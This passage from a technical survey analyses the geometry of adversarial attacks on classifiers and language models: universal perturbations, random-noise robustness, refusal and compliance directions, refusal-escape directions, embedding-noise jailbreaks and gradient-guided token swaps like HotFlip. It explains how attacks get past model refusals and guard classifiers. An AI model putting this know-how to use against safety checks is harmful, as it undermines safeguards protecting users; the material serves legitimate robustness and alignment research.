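A universal perturbation can't follow each input's own gradient, so the comparison uses the eigenvalues of *C*, the average outer product of the gradients. The mean squared slope along a unit vector *v* is *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Cv*, and its average over random *v* is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by *n*. If the top eigenvalue is a fraction *q* of that sum, the root-mean-square slope along its eigenvector is √(*qn*) times that of a random direction. For the 20-token prompt, an eigenvector with *q* = 10% would be about 91 times as steep as a random direction.

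### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

If the boundary between two decisions is flat and lies at a distance *r* from the input, a gradient step of length *r* reaches it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the distance to the boundary along a random line is, with high probability, on the order of √*n* times *r*, where *n* is the input's dimension.

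Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of the two cases, which they call semi-random noise. They pick a random subspace of *m* dimensions and find the shortest step within it that changes the decision. Its length is about √(*n*/*m*) times *r*. If *m* is 1% of *n*, the factor is 10, and they note that people might still not notice a change of that size in a complex image.

This result also shows how a tester who can see the classifier's scores but not its gradients could do better than guessing. For the 20-token prompt, 1% of the coordinates is 819 dimensions. The tester could measure the slope along 819 random directions and use the measurements to find the steepest direction in their span, which has about 1/10 of the gradient's slope. Keeping only the steepest of the 819 directions would give about 1/85 of the gradient's slope.

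The √*n* rule holds for a curved boundary only if the curve is slight. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius *R* of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A random step runs almost parallel to the boundary, and over a length of √*n* *r* the boundary can bend by about *nr*<sup>2</sup>/(2*R*). This is small compared with *r* only if *R* is much larger than *nr*/2, so their theorem requires *R* to be more than 5*n*/*m* times *r*. If the boundary bends towards the input more sharply than that, a random step can reach it much sooner.

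The predicted distances closely matched those measured on several image networks, which suggests that the decision boundaries near ordinary images are close to flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √*n* scaling for other kinds of noise and linear classifiers with random weights.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared distances to the decision boundary on handwritten digits and malware data. The boundary was closest in adversarial directions, farther away toward the nearest example from another class, and farthest toward random inputs.

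Higher image resolution also helps an optimised attack. On one dataset in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change per pixel that such an attack needed fell to about a fifteenth as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. Random noise gets no comparable advantage, because under the √*n* rule its typical size at each pixel must equal the whole length of the shortest adversarial change. The optimised attack can spread that length over all the pixels.

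### One vector for many images

In 2019, Cui and colleagues tested three kinds of vector, each time adding the same vector to every test image. The first was a universal perturbation from the active subspace, the second came from an earlier method that works through the images one by one, and the third was random. All had length 10. The researchers computed the first two from 100 training images when they attacked a single class, such as trousers, and from 200 when they attacked all classes, and they averaged the results over ten training sets.

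The images were small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For CIFAR-10, the classifier was VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. The table shows the share of test images whose predicted class changed.

| Test images | Active subspace | Earlier method | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 98.0% | 91.3% | 3.0% |
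| Fashion-MNIST, all 10 classes | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 84.5% | 57.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all 10 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 92.1% | 84.3% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

Over all classes, the active-subspace vector changed 4.4 times as many decisions as the random vector on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times as many on CIFAR-100. Both ratios are far below √3,072, or about 55, which is the factor the √*n* rule gives for images with 3,072 pixel values. One reason is that a rate can't exceed 100%. Another is that the rule is for short steps, and a length of 10 is large. The rule would equate a random vector of this length with a gradient step of about 0.18, so the images whose decisions the random vector changed were probably very close to a boundary, or the boundary curved towards them.

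Cui and colleagues say CIFAR-100 is easier to attack partly because it has many more classes. VGG-19 also classified only 71.9% of its unaltered test images correctly, so many of its decisions were probably marginal. A filter that separates only harmful from harmless has a single boundary, and for that reason alone random noise should do less damage to it.

In every dataset, the active-subspace vector did better on a single class than on all classes together. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the features that images of one class share. A filter's decisions on one category of harm might likewise have a stronger common direction than its decisions on all categories together, but these image experiments can't establish that.

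The comparison with the earlier method is less clear than the one with random vectors. Cui and colleagues stopped the earlier method after ten iterations to save time, although its original version had no limit, so it might have matched their method if it had run longer. On all of CIFAR-10, their method took 37 seconds and the shortened earlier method took 182. Their method also partly fitted its 200 training images, on which it changed 86.5% of the decisions.

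### What a residual network's spectrum implies

Universal perturbations changed a larger share of decisions in residual networks than in VGG-19, although one might expect the opposite because the eigenvalues of Cui and colleagues' residual network, the one with skip connections, declined more slowly. The perturbations changed 90% to 93% of the decisions of four residual networks, compared with 80% for VGG-19 in the same experiment. Even the vector computed for VGG-19 changed 77% to 84% of the residual networks' decisions.

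These results are compatible because the effect of a step depends on the size of the top eigenvalue, not on its share of the total. A classifier with eigenvalues 16, 8 and 8 has half of its sensitivity along the top direction, and one with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has 90%. But the typical slope along the top direction is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. Cui and colleagues also measured the slow decline at hidden layers, whereas the perturbations changed pixels.

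Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are also residual networks. Whether their eigenvalues decline slowly too is uncertain, because the evidence for a slow decline comes from one image network. If they do, a defender who monitors or removes a few top directions would leave much of the sensitivity untouched, but an attacker would still need only one steep direction.

### How many directions matter

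Tramèr and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions could each change a decision, using an upper limit on that number. If the slope along each of *k* perpendicular unit vectors is at least α times the gradient's length, then *k*α<sup>2</sup> can't exceed 1, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of these slopes add up to no more than the gradient's squared length. So *k* is at most 1/α<sup>2</sup>. The vectors can reach this limit if they are arranged symmetrically around the gradient, all at the same angle to it.

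If an attacker may take steps five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, a direction needs only one-fifth of the gradient's slope to reach it, and up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can qualify. Doubling the permitted step length raises this limit to 100. If the required fraction of the gradient's slope, α, is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of input dimensions, the limit is *n*. A full set of perpendicular directions can then qualify, each with the typical slope of a random direction.

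Tramèr and colleagues tested a small network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also worked on a second network. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, changed the first network's decision 99% of the time and the second's 89% of the time. With convolutional networks, the common design for images, the average fell to 15 directions, of which 2 also worked on a second network.

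*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 perpendicular directions for 30% of 500 test images on a larger image network, Inception v3. After one form of training against attacks, the search found none for about 80% of the images at the larger step sizes, but at least 90 for most of the remaining images. The paper attributes the zeros to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide to the decision boundary without moving the boundary much. A gradient search may therefore give a low count only because it missed directions that exist.

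These counts do not measure the size of the active subspace. A linear classifier has one active direction but 25 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions if the permitted step is five times the distance to the boundary. A step along any of the 25 reaches the boundary because each direction points partly along the gradient.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, asked instead how few directions account for an attack's effect. They trained a convolutional network on the same kind of digits and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Changes of up to 10% of the image's length succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. They then computed seven directions for each image from the network's weights and which of its units were active. Removing the attack's components along those directions lowered the success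 rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it only to 25.42%.

About two-thirds of the attack's effect depended on seven of 784 dimensions. The seven directions differ from image to image, so they are not a universal subspace. There are seven because the method produces one direction for each nonlinear layer, and this network had seven such layers when written in the form the method requires. The number is therefore not an estimate of how many directions matter.

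Johnson and Rim also stepped directly along each of the seven directions, forwards and backwards, by up to 30% of the image's length. This changed 7.79% of the decisions, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. So the directions were important to the attack, but single steps along them were far weaker than AutoAttack, even when they were up to three times as long. Johnson and Rim suggest that the construction extends to attention layers, which transformers use, but leave open whether the directions would matter as much there.

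In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024), Bayer, Becker and colleagues studied 375 patches optimised to interfere with a detector of people in photographs. The patches lowered the detector's average precision from 0.96 to 0.57. Versions rebuilt from only 64 principal components lowered it to 0.70, two-thirds of the full effect. But plain grey patches lowered it to 0.84, so part of that effect came from covering the image. In a test on one photograph, random patches did only slightly more damage than grey ones.

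### Random noise in language models

Language models also tolerate random changes of moderate size. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes adding a random vector to the activations of GPT-2-XL, an early language model. A random vector as long as one that made the model's text angrier did not visibly change the kind of text it produced, but a random vector ten times as long did. Even the shorter random vector, however, changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. A direction can therefore disturb a model's output a lot without pushing it towards any particular behaviour.

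Hsu and colleagues similarly found that steering with random directions at a fixed strength gave modest gains on only a few of their tasks. The most sensitive directions are not necessarily useful for control either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses second derivatives to identify directions in which tiny changes to a steering vector cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases.

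Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that random noise in prompt embeddings eventually drew harmful output from all six open-weight models they tested, which appears to conflict with the √*n* argument. Two of those models had already complied with nearly every request without noise. For the other four, the explanation probably involves factors the argument leaves out, namely how close the prompts were to a boundary, how many times the researchers tried, and how long the noise vectors were.

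If a 20-token prompt's embeddings lie 0.01 from a flat boundary, a gradient step of 0.01 reaches it. A random step of length 2.86 typically moves the prompt 0.01 towards or away from the boundary, and crosses it about 16% of the time. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, each with success probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 97% for *p* = 0.16 and *k* = 20. The random step is 286 times as long as the gradient step, but this may not matter to an attacker who can edit embeddings freely.

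Dubey and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any attempt produced harmful output. For comparison, they also ran each prompt repeatedly without noise, which matters because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. A few prompts needed many more attempts with noise than they were given without it. Cui and colleagues tried each random vector only once on each image, so their 17.0% doesn't measure the same thing as the language-model result.

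The noise was also often at least as long as the embeddings. At such lengths curvature matters, and the gradient does not measure it. For a random step of length *R* in *n* dimensions, the slope raises or lowers the score by about *R*/√*n* times the gradient's length. Curvature adds *hR*<sup>2</sup>/2 on average, where *h* is the mean second derivative over all directions, and this term does not shrink as *n* grows.

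For example, if the gradient has length 1, *n* = 10,000 and *h* = 0.001, a random step of length 1 changes the score by about 0.01 through the slope and 0.0005 through the curvature. At length 100, the slope contributes about 1 and the curvature 5. Long random steps can therefore push most scores the same way, even though short ones are equally likely to raise or lower a score.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, shifted the activations of a seven-billion-parameter chat model in random directions by increasing distances. Without a shift, the model withstood more than 99% of harmful prompts. This rate fell gradually over short distances, then sharply within a narrow range. The sharp drop came at greater distances in deeper layers. They conclude that a closed boundary surrounds the activations of harmful prompts.

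If the boundary were flat, half of all random directions would lead away from it, so a single random shift could cross it for at most about half of the prompts, however long the shift. Losses well above half would therefore be evidence that the boundary curves around the harmful prompts. However, a long enough shift may also cause such losses by destroying the information that the model needs to recognise a harmful request. The greater distances in deeper layers are also ambiguous, because activations usually grow longer with depth and the same shift is therefore a smaller relative change.

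## Which directions move safety decisions in language models?

Researchers can compute the gradient of a guard model's score, but a chatbot without a separate filter refuses in words. To study its refusals with gradients, researchers first need a number inside the model that tracks whether it will answer or refuse. The directions they find depend on which number they use, and a direction that predicts refusals well may have little effect on whether the model refuses.

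### A surrogate for the built-in classifier

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues assume that the last activation before a reply determines whether the model refuses. Under this assumption, any model that sometimes refuses contains a safety classifier in a broad sense, because some activations lead to refusals and the rest to answers. They also hypothesize that the classifier takes up only part of the model and that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read its decision.

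The small classifiers they trained on the early layers test this. They call each one a surrogate classifier and build it in three steps:

1. Keep the model's first few layers and discard the rest.
2. Run the full model on a set of prompts, and use a separate text classifier to label each reply as a refusal or an answer.
3. Train a weighted sum of the activation at the prompt's last token to predict these labels.

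The labels include the model's mistakes, because the surrogate should copy the model's decisions, not improve on them.

They tried this on four chat models, each with fewer than nine billion parameters, using two sets of prompts. One set combined 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 520 harmless rewrites that had the same structure. The other was a sample of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. The best surrogates reached an F1 above 80% with a fifth of the layers, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always predicts a refusal would score 67% if half of the replies were refusals.

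Small surrogates also learned the style of their training prompts. When trained on AdvBench, the surrogate of Google's Gemma needed about 20% of the layers to reach an F1 of 0.9 on other AdvBench prompts, but about 50% to reach the same score on OR-Bench.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran a harder test with inputs that GCG had optimised against the full model and that had changed its decision from refusing to answering. They measured how many of these inputs the surrogate also classified as answered. The share levelled off only once the surrogate contained at least half of the model's layers. For three of the models it settled at 60% to 80% on AdvBench and above 80% on OR-Bench, and for Llama 2 it exceeded 95%. However, a surrogate that never predicted a refusal would score 100% on this measure.

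In the reverse test, inputs optimised against a surrogate that had about half of the full model's layers changed the full model's decision in roughly 70% of cases or more. For Llama 2, this was well above the 22% success rate of the same search run directly on the full model. The surrogate's gradient therefore points along directions that the full model's decision depends on, which a high F1 alone could not show.

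The transfer rate did not keep rising with the surrogate's size. For three models, it peaked when the surrogate included about 60% of the model's layers, which fits the idea that later layers mostly add information unrelated to safety. Every surrogate started at the first layer, so these tests can suggest where the built-in classifier ends, but not where it begins.

### One refusal direction or several?

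A simpler approach needs no training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Removing the activations' component along this direction suppressed refusals, and adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests.

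These interventions show that the direction influences refusal, but not that it is the only one that does. Suppose a model refuses whenever *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1, and a harmful prompt produces the activation (0.8, 0.8). Removing either coordinate leaves a sum of 0.8, so the model answers. Each of the two perpendicular directions would therefore pass the test for a single refusal direction.

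Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1), meaning every positive mixture of the two, would also work. For example, removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.128, −0.096), whose sum is close to zero. Not every direction in the plane works, though, since removing the component along (1, −1)/√2 changes nothing, because the activation has no such component. The set of positive mixtures is called a cone.

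Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such cones in real models. They used gradients to optimise directions for their effect on refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They also warned that perpendicular directions may not act independently, because later layers can mix them.

Standard methods can return different directions even from the same activations. Suppose refused and answered prompts differ by 4 on average along the first coordinate and by 1 along the second, and the variances within each group are 16 and 1. The difference of means is (4, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.25, 1). The angle between these two directions is about 62 degrees.

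The probe gives more weight to the second coordinate because it is less noisy, but that doesn't show which coordinates the later layers use. Those layers might use only the first coordinate to produce a refusal, in which case the probe's direction would separate the two groups well, but moving along it would do little to change the decision. They might also respond to a third coordinate whose average is the same in both groups, which neither method would find. A gradient of the decision would find it, because it measures how the decision responds to a change in each coordinate.

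### Separate attacks with similar directions

LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* that gradient attacks tend to find similar directions, though independent searches might be expected to find different ones if many can change the decision. They use Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction as a reference and distinguish it from compliance directions, which lead from refusal towards answering. Earlier work had found several compliance directions.

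LeVi and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between compliance directions while GCG optimised inputs for Llama 2 on prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They describe searches on different prompts as gradually converging on similar compliance directions. Later searches were more successful and needed less computation when they started from the results for earlier prompts.

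The abstract describes the end point as "a single compliance direction", but the introduction describes only similar directions. The introduction's wording is safer because two directions can be far more alike than chance and still be far from identical. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64.

The runs may have converged because the model's refusals share a weak direction, which a large top eigenvalue of the averaged gradients would suggest. The convergence could also come from the runs' shared method and model, their similar objectives, and the unusual kind of text they all added. Comparing the runs with unoptimised text of equal length would show how much of the similarity comes from adding any odd text.

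### Refusal-escape directions

A compliance direction in activation space is not enough to determine which change to the input would produce it, or whether that change would leave the request intact. The model could also answer a changed input because it no longer recognises the request as harmful. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) try to separate these effects by looking for changes to the input embeddings that make an answer more likely while the model still interprets the request as harmful.

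Let *X* be the prompt's embeddings and *H*(*X*) the model's final activations. Let *Y* be a unit direction in the final activation space that points from refusing towards answering. The answer score is the component of *H* along *Y*. Its gradient with respect to the input is *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y*, where *J*(*X*) is the Jacobian of the final activations with respect to the embeddings. The transposed Jacobian thus maps a direction in the final activation space to a direction in the input space.

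The theory then assumes that around a harmful prompt there is an open region in which the model interprets the request correctly, and that at each point of this region a subspace *U*(*X*) contains every direction along which that interpretation changes to first order. If *P<sub>U</sub>* is the projection onto this subspace, the refusal-escape direction is what remains of the gradient after removing that part:

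$$R(X)=(I-P_U)\,J(X)^{\top}Y$$

For example, let *x*<sub>1</sub> be perceived harm and let the answer score be *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2*x*<sub>1</sub>. The gradient is (−2, 1), so following it would mostly reduce perceived harm. Setting its first coordinate to zero gives the refusal-escape direction (0, 1), which raises the answer score at a rate of 1 without changing *x*<sub>1</sub>. If the score were −2*x*<sub>1</sub>, it would depend only on perceived harm and *R* would be zero.

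Chen and colleagues prove that, among steps that preserve the perceived harm to first order, only the part along *R* changes the answer score to first order. The steepest such step therefore points along *R*, and its slope is the length of *R*. (When *Y* is a subspace of several directions instead of one, each has its own *R*, and together these form a subspace too.)

A real jailbreak is a large change, so they picture it as a continuous path *X*(η) from the original embeddings to the altered ones. The slopes along the path add up to the total change in the answer score:

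$$\Delta=\int X'(\eta)\cdot J^{\top}Y\,d\eta$$

If every small step along the path preserves the perceived harm, the whole change must come from refusal-escape directions, which may change as the input moves. This account applies to embeddings, and the intermediate points generally don't correspond to any text. Searches over text can target refusal directions too, but they must also find suitable tokens.

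### Tracing the direction through the layers

Chen and colleagues also ask which parts of a model give rise to *R*. Their method carries the harm subspace forward through the layers and the answer direction backward, then compares the two at every step. If layer *t* has the Jacobian *J<sub>t</sub>*, then

$$U_{t+1}=J_tU_t,\qquad G_t=J_t^{\top}G_{t+1}$$

starting from *U*<sub>0</sub> = *U* at the input and *G<sub>T</sub>* = *Y* at the end. At each layer, they split *G<sub>t</sub>* into a part *A<sub>t</sub>* inside the harm subspace and a part *R<sub>t</sub>* perpendicular to it.

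Going back through one layer, *R*<sub>*t*+1</sub> stays perpendicular to the harm subspace. The reason is that for any *u* in *U<sub>t</sub>*, the product of *J<sub>t</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*R*<sub>*t*+1</sub> with *u* equals the product of *R*<sub>*t*+1</sub> with *J<sub>t</sub>u*, which lies in *U*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, so it is zero. *A*<sub>*t*+1</sub> has no such guarantee, and some of it can end up outside *U<sub>t</sub>*. This part is the leakage *B<sub>t</sub>*:

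$$R_t=B_t+J_t^{\top}R_{t+1}$$

Applying the formula layer by layer shows that the refusal-escape direction is the sum of all the leakages and one terminal source, each carried back to the input. The terminal source is the part of *Y* that lies outside the harm subspace at the final layer.

A one-layer model shows how these terms combine. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> again be the perceived harm, and let the layer turn (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) into (−*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Changing *x*<sub>1</sub> moves the output in the direction (1, 1), so the final harm subspace is the line spanned by (1, 1). The table gives the results when *Y* uses the second output as the answer score and when it uses the first.

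| Answer score | Leakage | Terminal source | Refusal-escape direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> | (0, ½) | (0, ½) | (0, 1) |
| −*x*<sub>1</sub> | (0, ½) | (0, −½) | (0, 0) |

The terms reinforce each other in the first row and cancel in the second. Chen and colleagues describe the terminal source as a side channel, a way to influence answering that bypasses the model's interpretation of harm, but a large terminal source is not enough to establish one, because another term may cancel it. In the second row, the terminal source is not zero even though the answer depends on perceived harm alone.

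For transformers, Chen and colleagues further divide the leakage by the operation that causes it: attention, which mixes information between tokens; the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately; normalisation, which rescales each token's vector; and residual wiring, the skip connections. With the terminal source, these make five families that sum to exactly *R*.

### The conditional trade-off

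Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training cannot completely remove refusal-escape directions without changing how the model answers harmless requests. The proof assumes that all the functions involved are real-analytic, meaning that each equals a power series around every point. If such a function is zero on any open piece of a connected region, it is zero on the whole region.

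The analysis starts with normalisation, residual wiring and the terminal source. Each one's contribution either vanishes throughout the region or is nonzero on a dense open subset of it. Unless special alignment conditions hold, other components must therefore compensate. In the theory, these are attention and the MLPs, which have the most freedom to represent different functions. They can change the surrounding geometry, produce leakage that cancels the other terms, or block the route back to the input.

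Suppose that removing *R* around harmful prompts requires attention and the MLPs to have a combined effect *E<sub>h</sub>*, and that answering harmless prompts well requires a combined effect *E<sub>b</sub>*. If the actual effect equals *E<sub>h</sub>* on an open region around harmful prompts, it equals *E<sub>h</sub>* throughout the larger connected region, including around the harmless prompts. It can then equal *E<sub>b</sub>* around the harmless prompts only if *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* are the same function.

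The same thing happens on a line. A real-analytic function that equals *x*<sup>2</sup> between 0 and 1 equals *x*<sup>2</sup> everywhere, so it can't equal *x* between 2 and 3. But a polynomial of high enough degree can stay within 0.001 of *x*<sup>2</sup> on the first interval and within 0.001 of *x* on the second. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect solution but not good approximations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing *R* below some threshold may be enough in practice, and leave what that would require to future work.

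The condition that *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* differ is plausible, but the paper does not prove it for any actual model. The theorem also requires *R* to vanish on an open region of embedding space. But real prompts are isolated points, and an analytic function can take any prescribed values at finitely many points. So a model could in principle have no refusal-escape direction at any prompt of limited length without contradicting the theorem.

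The theorem is even more limited for some architectures. In a model that sends different inputs through different subnetworks, the functions are analytic only among inputs that take the same route, so the theorem does not apply to a harmful and a harmless prompt that take different routes.

### Experiments on refusal-escape directions

Chen and colleagues tested five attack methods on five chat models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each combination of model and attack method yielded 100 pairs of prompts, for a total of 2,500 pairs. Each pair contained a harmful prompt that the model refused and an altered version that it answered.

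Measuring *R* requires choosing *Y* and *U*. *Y* was the difference between the two prompts' logits at the last token, carried back through the output matrix to the final activations. *U* was the input gradient of the resulting answer score at the original prompt. The reasoning was that a model's choice to refuse a plainly harmful prompt should depend mainly on perceived harm. *R* is zero by definition at the original prompt, since *U* contains the whole gradient there.

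An altered prompt is usually longer than the original, so they aligned the two and filled the gaps in the original with zero vectors. After this padding, the contributions from the different sources no longer cancelled, and *R* was no longer zero. The terminal source was the most stable and prominent contributor.

The presence of *R* is unsurprising because the chosen *U* has no component at the added positions, so the definition counts any slope there as refusal-escape. The result shows that the answer score responds to the added positions, but not that the model's perception of harm stays the same when something fills them.

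They next followed the straight path between the two versions and computed what proportion of the slope along it came from *R*. This ratio was close to 1 for all models and attack methods. However, in three of the five methods, the altered prompt contains the entire original prompt. If the alignment matches the retained tokens, the path changes only the added positions, where *U* is zero, so the ratio must be exactly 1.

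The other two methods rewrite the prompt, so their ratios are not fixed in advance. But the chosen *U* is a single direction in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and most directions in that space are nearly perpendicular to it. Removing *U* would therefore usually leave a ratio close to 1 for these methods as well.

The experiments also recorded how far along the path the model first stopped refusing. This often happened within the first 5% for the two Qwen3 models, and typically between 20% and 60% for the Llama and Gemma models. The choice of *U* does not explain these differences, which suggest that the Qwen3 refusals are more fragile in embedding space. But the judge, Qwen3Guard, classified replies only by whether they were refusals. An incoherent reply to embeddings partway along the path could therefore count as a success, which might make some changes seem earlier than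 they were.

The central assumption, that perceived harm has its own local subspace, is still untested because no experiment measured perceived harm separately from refusal. A probe for harmfulness, trained without reference to refusals, could supply an independent *U* and let testers check whether perceived harm stays constant along the path. Chen and colleagues list such independent measurements as future work, along with comparisons to failed attacks and harmless rewrites, and a test of whether suppressing *R* prevents jailbreaks.

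### A toxicity subspace from gradients

*R* separates two influences on a refusal. Researchers who want to reduce toxic text must similarly separate features that contribute to toxicity from features that only accompany it. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods, which use probes or differences between average activations, find directions that correlate with toxicity labels. These methods never examine how changing an activation affects the model's output, so the directions they find may not cause toxicity.

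Singh and colleagues therefore build their subspace from gradients. They have a model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, and a toxicity classifier scores each whole continuation. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score by more than a set amount. For each toxic token, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final-layer activation and scale it to length 1. They then stack the gradients and take the singular value decomposition, whose top *k* directions span the toxicity subspace.

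This is the active-subspace calculation in activation space, with one difference. Because every gradient has length 1, the eigenvalues measure how well the gradients agree in direction and ignore how steep they are. While the model writes, the method shrinks each final activation's component in the subspace:

$$h'=h-\beta Ph$$

Here *P* is the projection onto the subspace, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At β = 1 the component disappears.

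The table compares the method with the unmodified models and with DETOX, an earlier method that finds toxic subspaces from differences between activations on toxic and non-toxic text. Each cell gives the average toxicity score in percent, followed by the perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Unmodified | Gradient subspace | DETOX |
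|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 / 7.71 | 31.39 / 9.19 | 34.78 / 8.94 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 / 8.96 | 25.94 / 12.18 | 28.73 / 10.52 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 / 13.35 | 36.21 / 15.31 | 42.33 / 16.01 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 / 30.01 | 53.93 / 30.16 | 24.49 / 33.46 |

On the three larger models, the gradient subspace reduced toxicity by 29% to 38%, somewhat more than DETOX did. On both Mistral models, it also raised perplexity more than DETOX did. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and question-answering tasks changed by less than half a percentage point. These results show that the subspace influences toxic output in those models and is not merely correlated with it.

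The gradient method had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the representational capacity for this kind of control. But DETOX more than halved the same model's toxicity, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. Directions found from correlations can evidently also be causal. Gradients describe the effect of small steps, so a direction found from them can have little effect when the change is larger.

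The two approaches also seem to find partly different directions. On Mistral-7B, adding the gradient method to DETOX lowered toxicity from 34.78% to 29.68%, a lower rate than the gradient method achieved alone.

The formula for the gradient suggests what the toxicity subspace contains. If the output layer is linear, with a vector *w<sub>v</sub>* for each token *v* and predicted probabilities *p<sub>v</sub>*, the gradient of the log-probability of token *y* is

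$$w_y-\sum_v p_vw_v$$

The gradient is the toxic token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The top directions therefore summarise where the output vectors of toxic words lie. Removing these directions should work well against swear words but less well against hostility expressed in ordinary words, even though the classifier scored whole continuations.

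Projection doesn't require knowing which way along a direction toxicity increases, so it can raise a toxic word's score as well as lower it. If the toxic direction is (1, 0) and β is 0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), which lowers the score, but (−2, 1) becomes (−1, 1), which raises it. The method helps on average only if activations that lead to toxic text mostly have positive components along the toxic direction.

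Intervening selectively should avoid some of this damage. When Singh and colleagues applied the projection to Mistral-7B only where a classifier predicted toxicity, the toxicity score fell to 28.60% and perplexity was 8.58, both better than with the constant intervention.

No published work appears to apply active-subspace analysis to a text guard model. Singh and colleagues' calculation comes close, but it concerns a model that writes text. Repeating it at the last layer of a guard model would reveal very little, because the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is linear in the final activation. The active subspace therefore has one dimension, as it does for a linear probe. A useful analysis would have to use earlier activations or the embeddings.

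## How does a direction become text?

A gradient at the embeddings shows how to move each token's vector, but a user can only replace one token with another. Each replacement moves the embedding from the old token's vector to the new one's, and few of these moves point close to the gradient's direction. If the moves from one token to 32,000 others pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of them would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.065 with the gradient, and more than 99% of its squared length would be perpendicular to the gradient. Real embeddings are not random, and some tokens may align better than this, but a search over text still has to choose among large moves that are mostly perpendicular to the gradient.

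### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let *f* be the score that the search should lower. If a token with embedding *e*<sub>new</sub> replaces one with embedding *e*<sub>old</sub>, the score changes by approximately

$$(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})^{\top}\nabla f$$

where the gradient is the one at that token's position. Given the gradient, each estimate takes a single dot product.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for text. The attack targeted a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. Each character is represented as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing one character to another moves the 1, and the estimated effect is the difference between two entries of the gradient. Comparing the changes exactly would require running the classifier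 once for each possible change, whereas *HotFlip* needs one forward and one backward pass. On average, changing about 4% of a story's characters was enough to make the classifier choose the wrong topic.

The estimate is exact if *f* is linear in the embeddings, but otherwise it can rank swaps in the wrong order. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number *e* and the unsafe score is (*e* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The current token has *e* = 0, so the score is 1 and the gradient is −2.

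| Swap to | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *e* = 3 | −5 | 4 |

The gradient ranks the swap to 3, which quadruples the score, above the swap to 1, which minimises it. Computing the true score of both candidates would reveal the mistake.

The error comes from the length of the swap. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the dot product depends on both how well a swap aligns with the gradient and how far it moves the embedding, so a long, poorly aligned swap can outrank a short, well-aligned one. In the example, adding the squared distance to each prediction gives the true scores, −1 + 1 = 0 and −5 + 9 = 4, because the squared distance accounts for the curvature that the gradient leaves out. A real model curves differently in different directions, so no single distance penalty can correct every estimate.

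### From HotFlip to GCG

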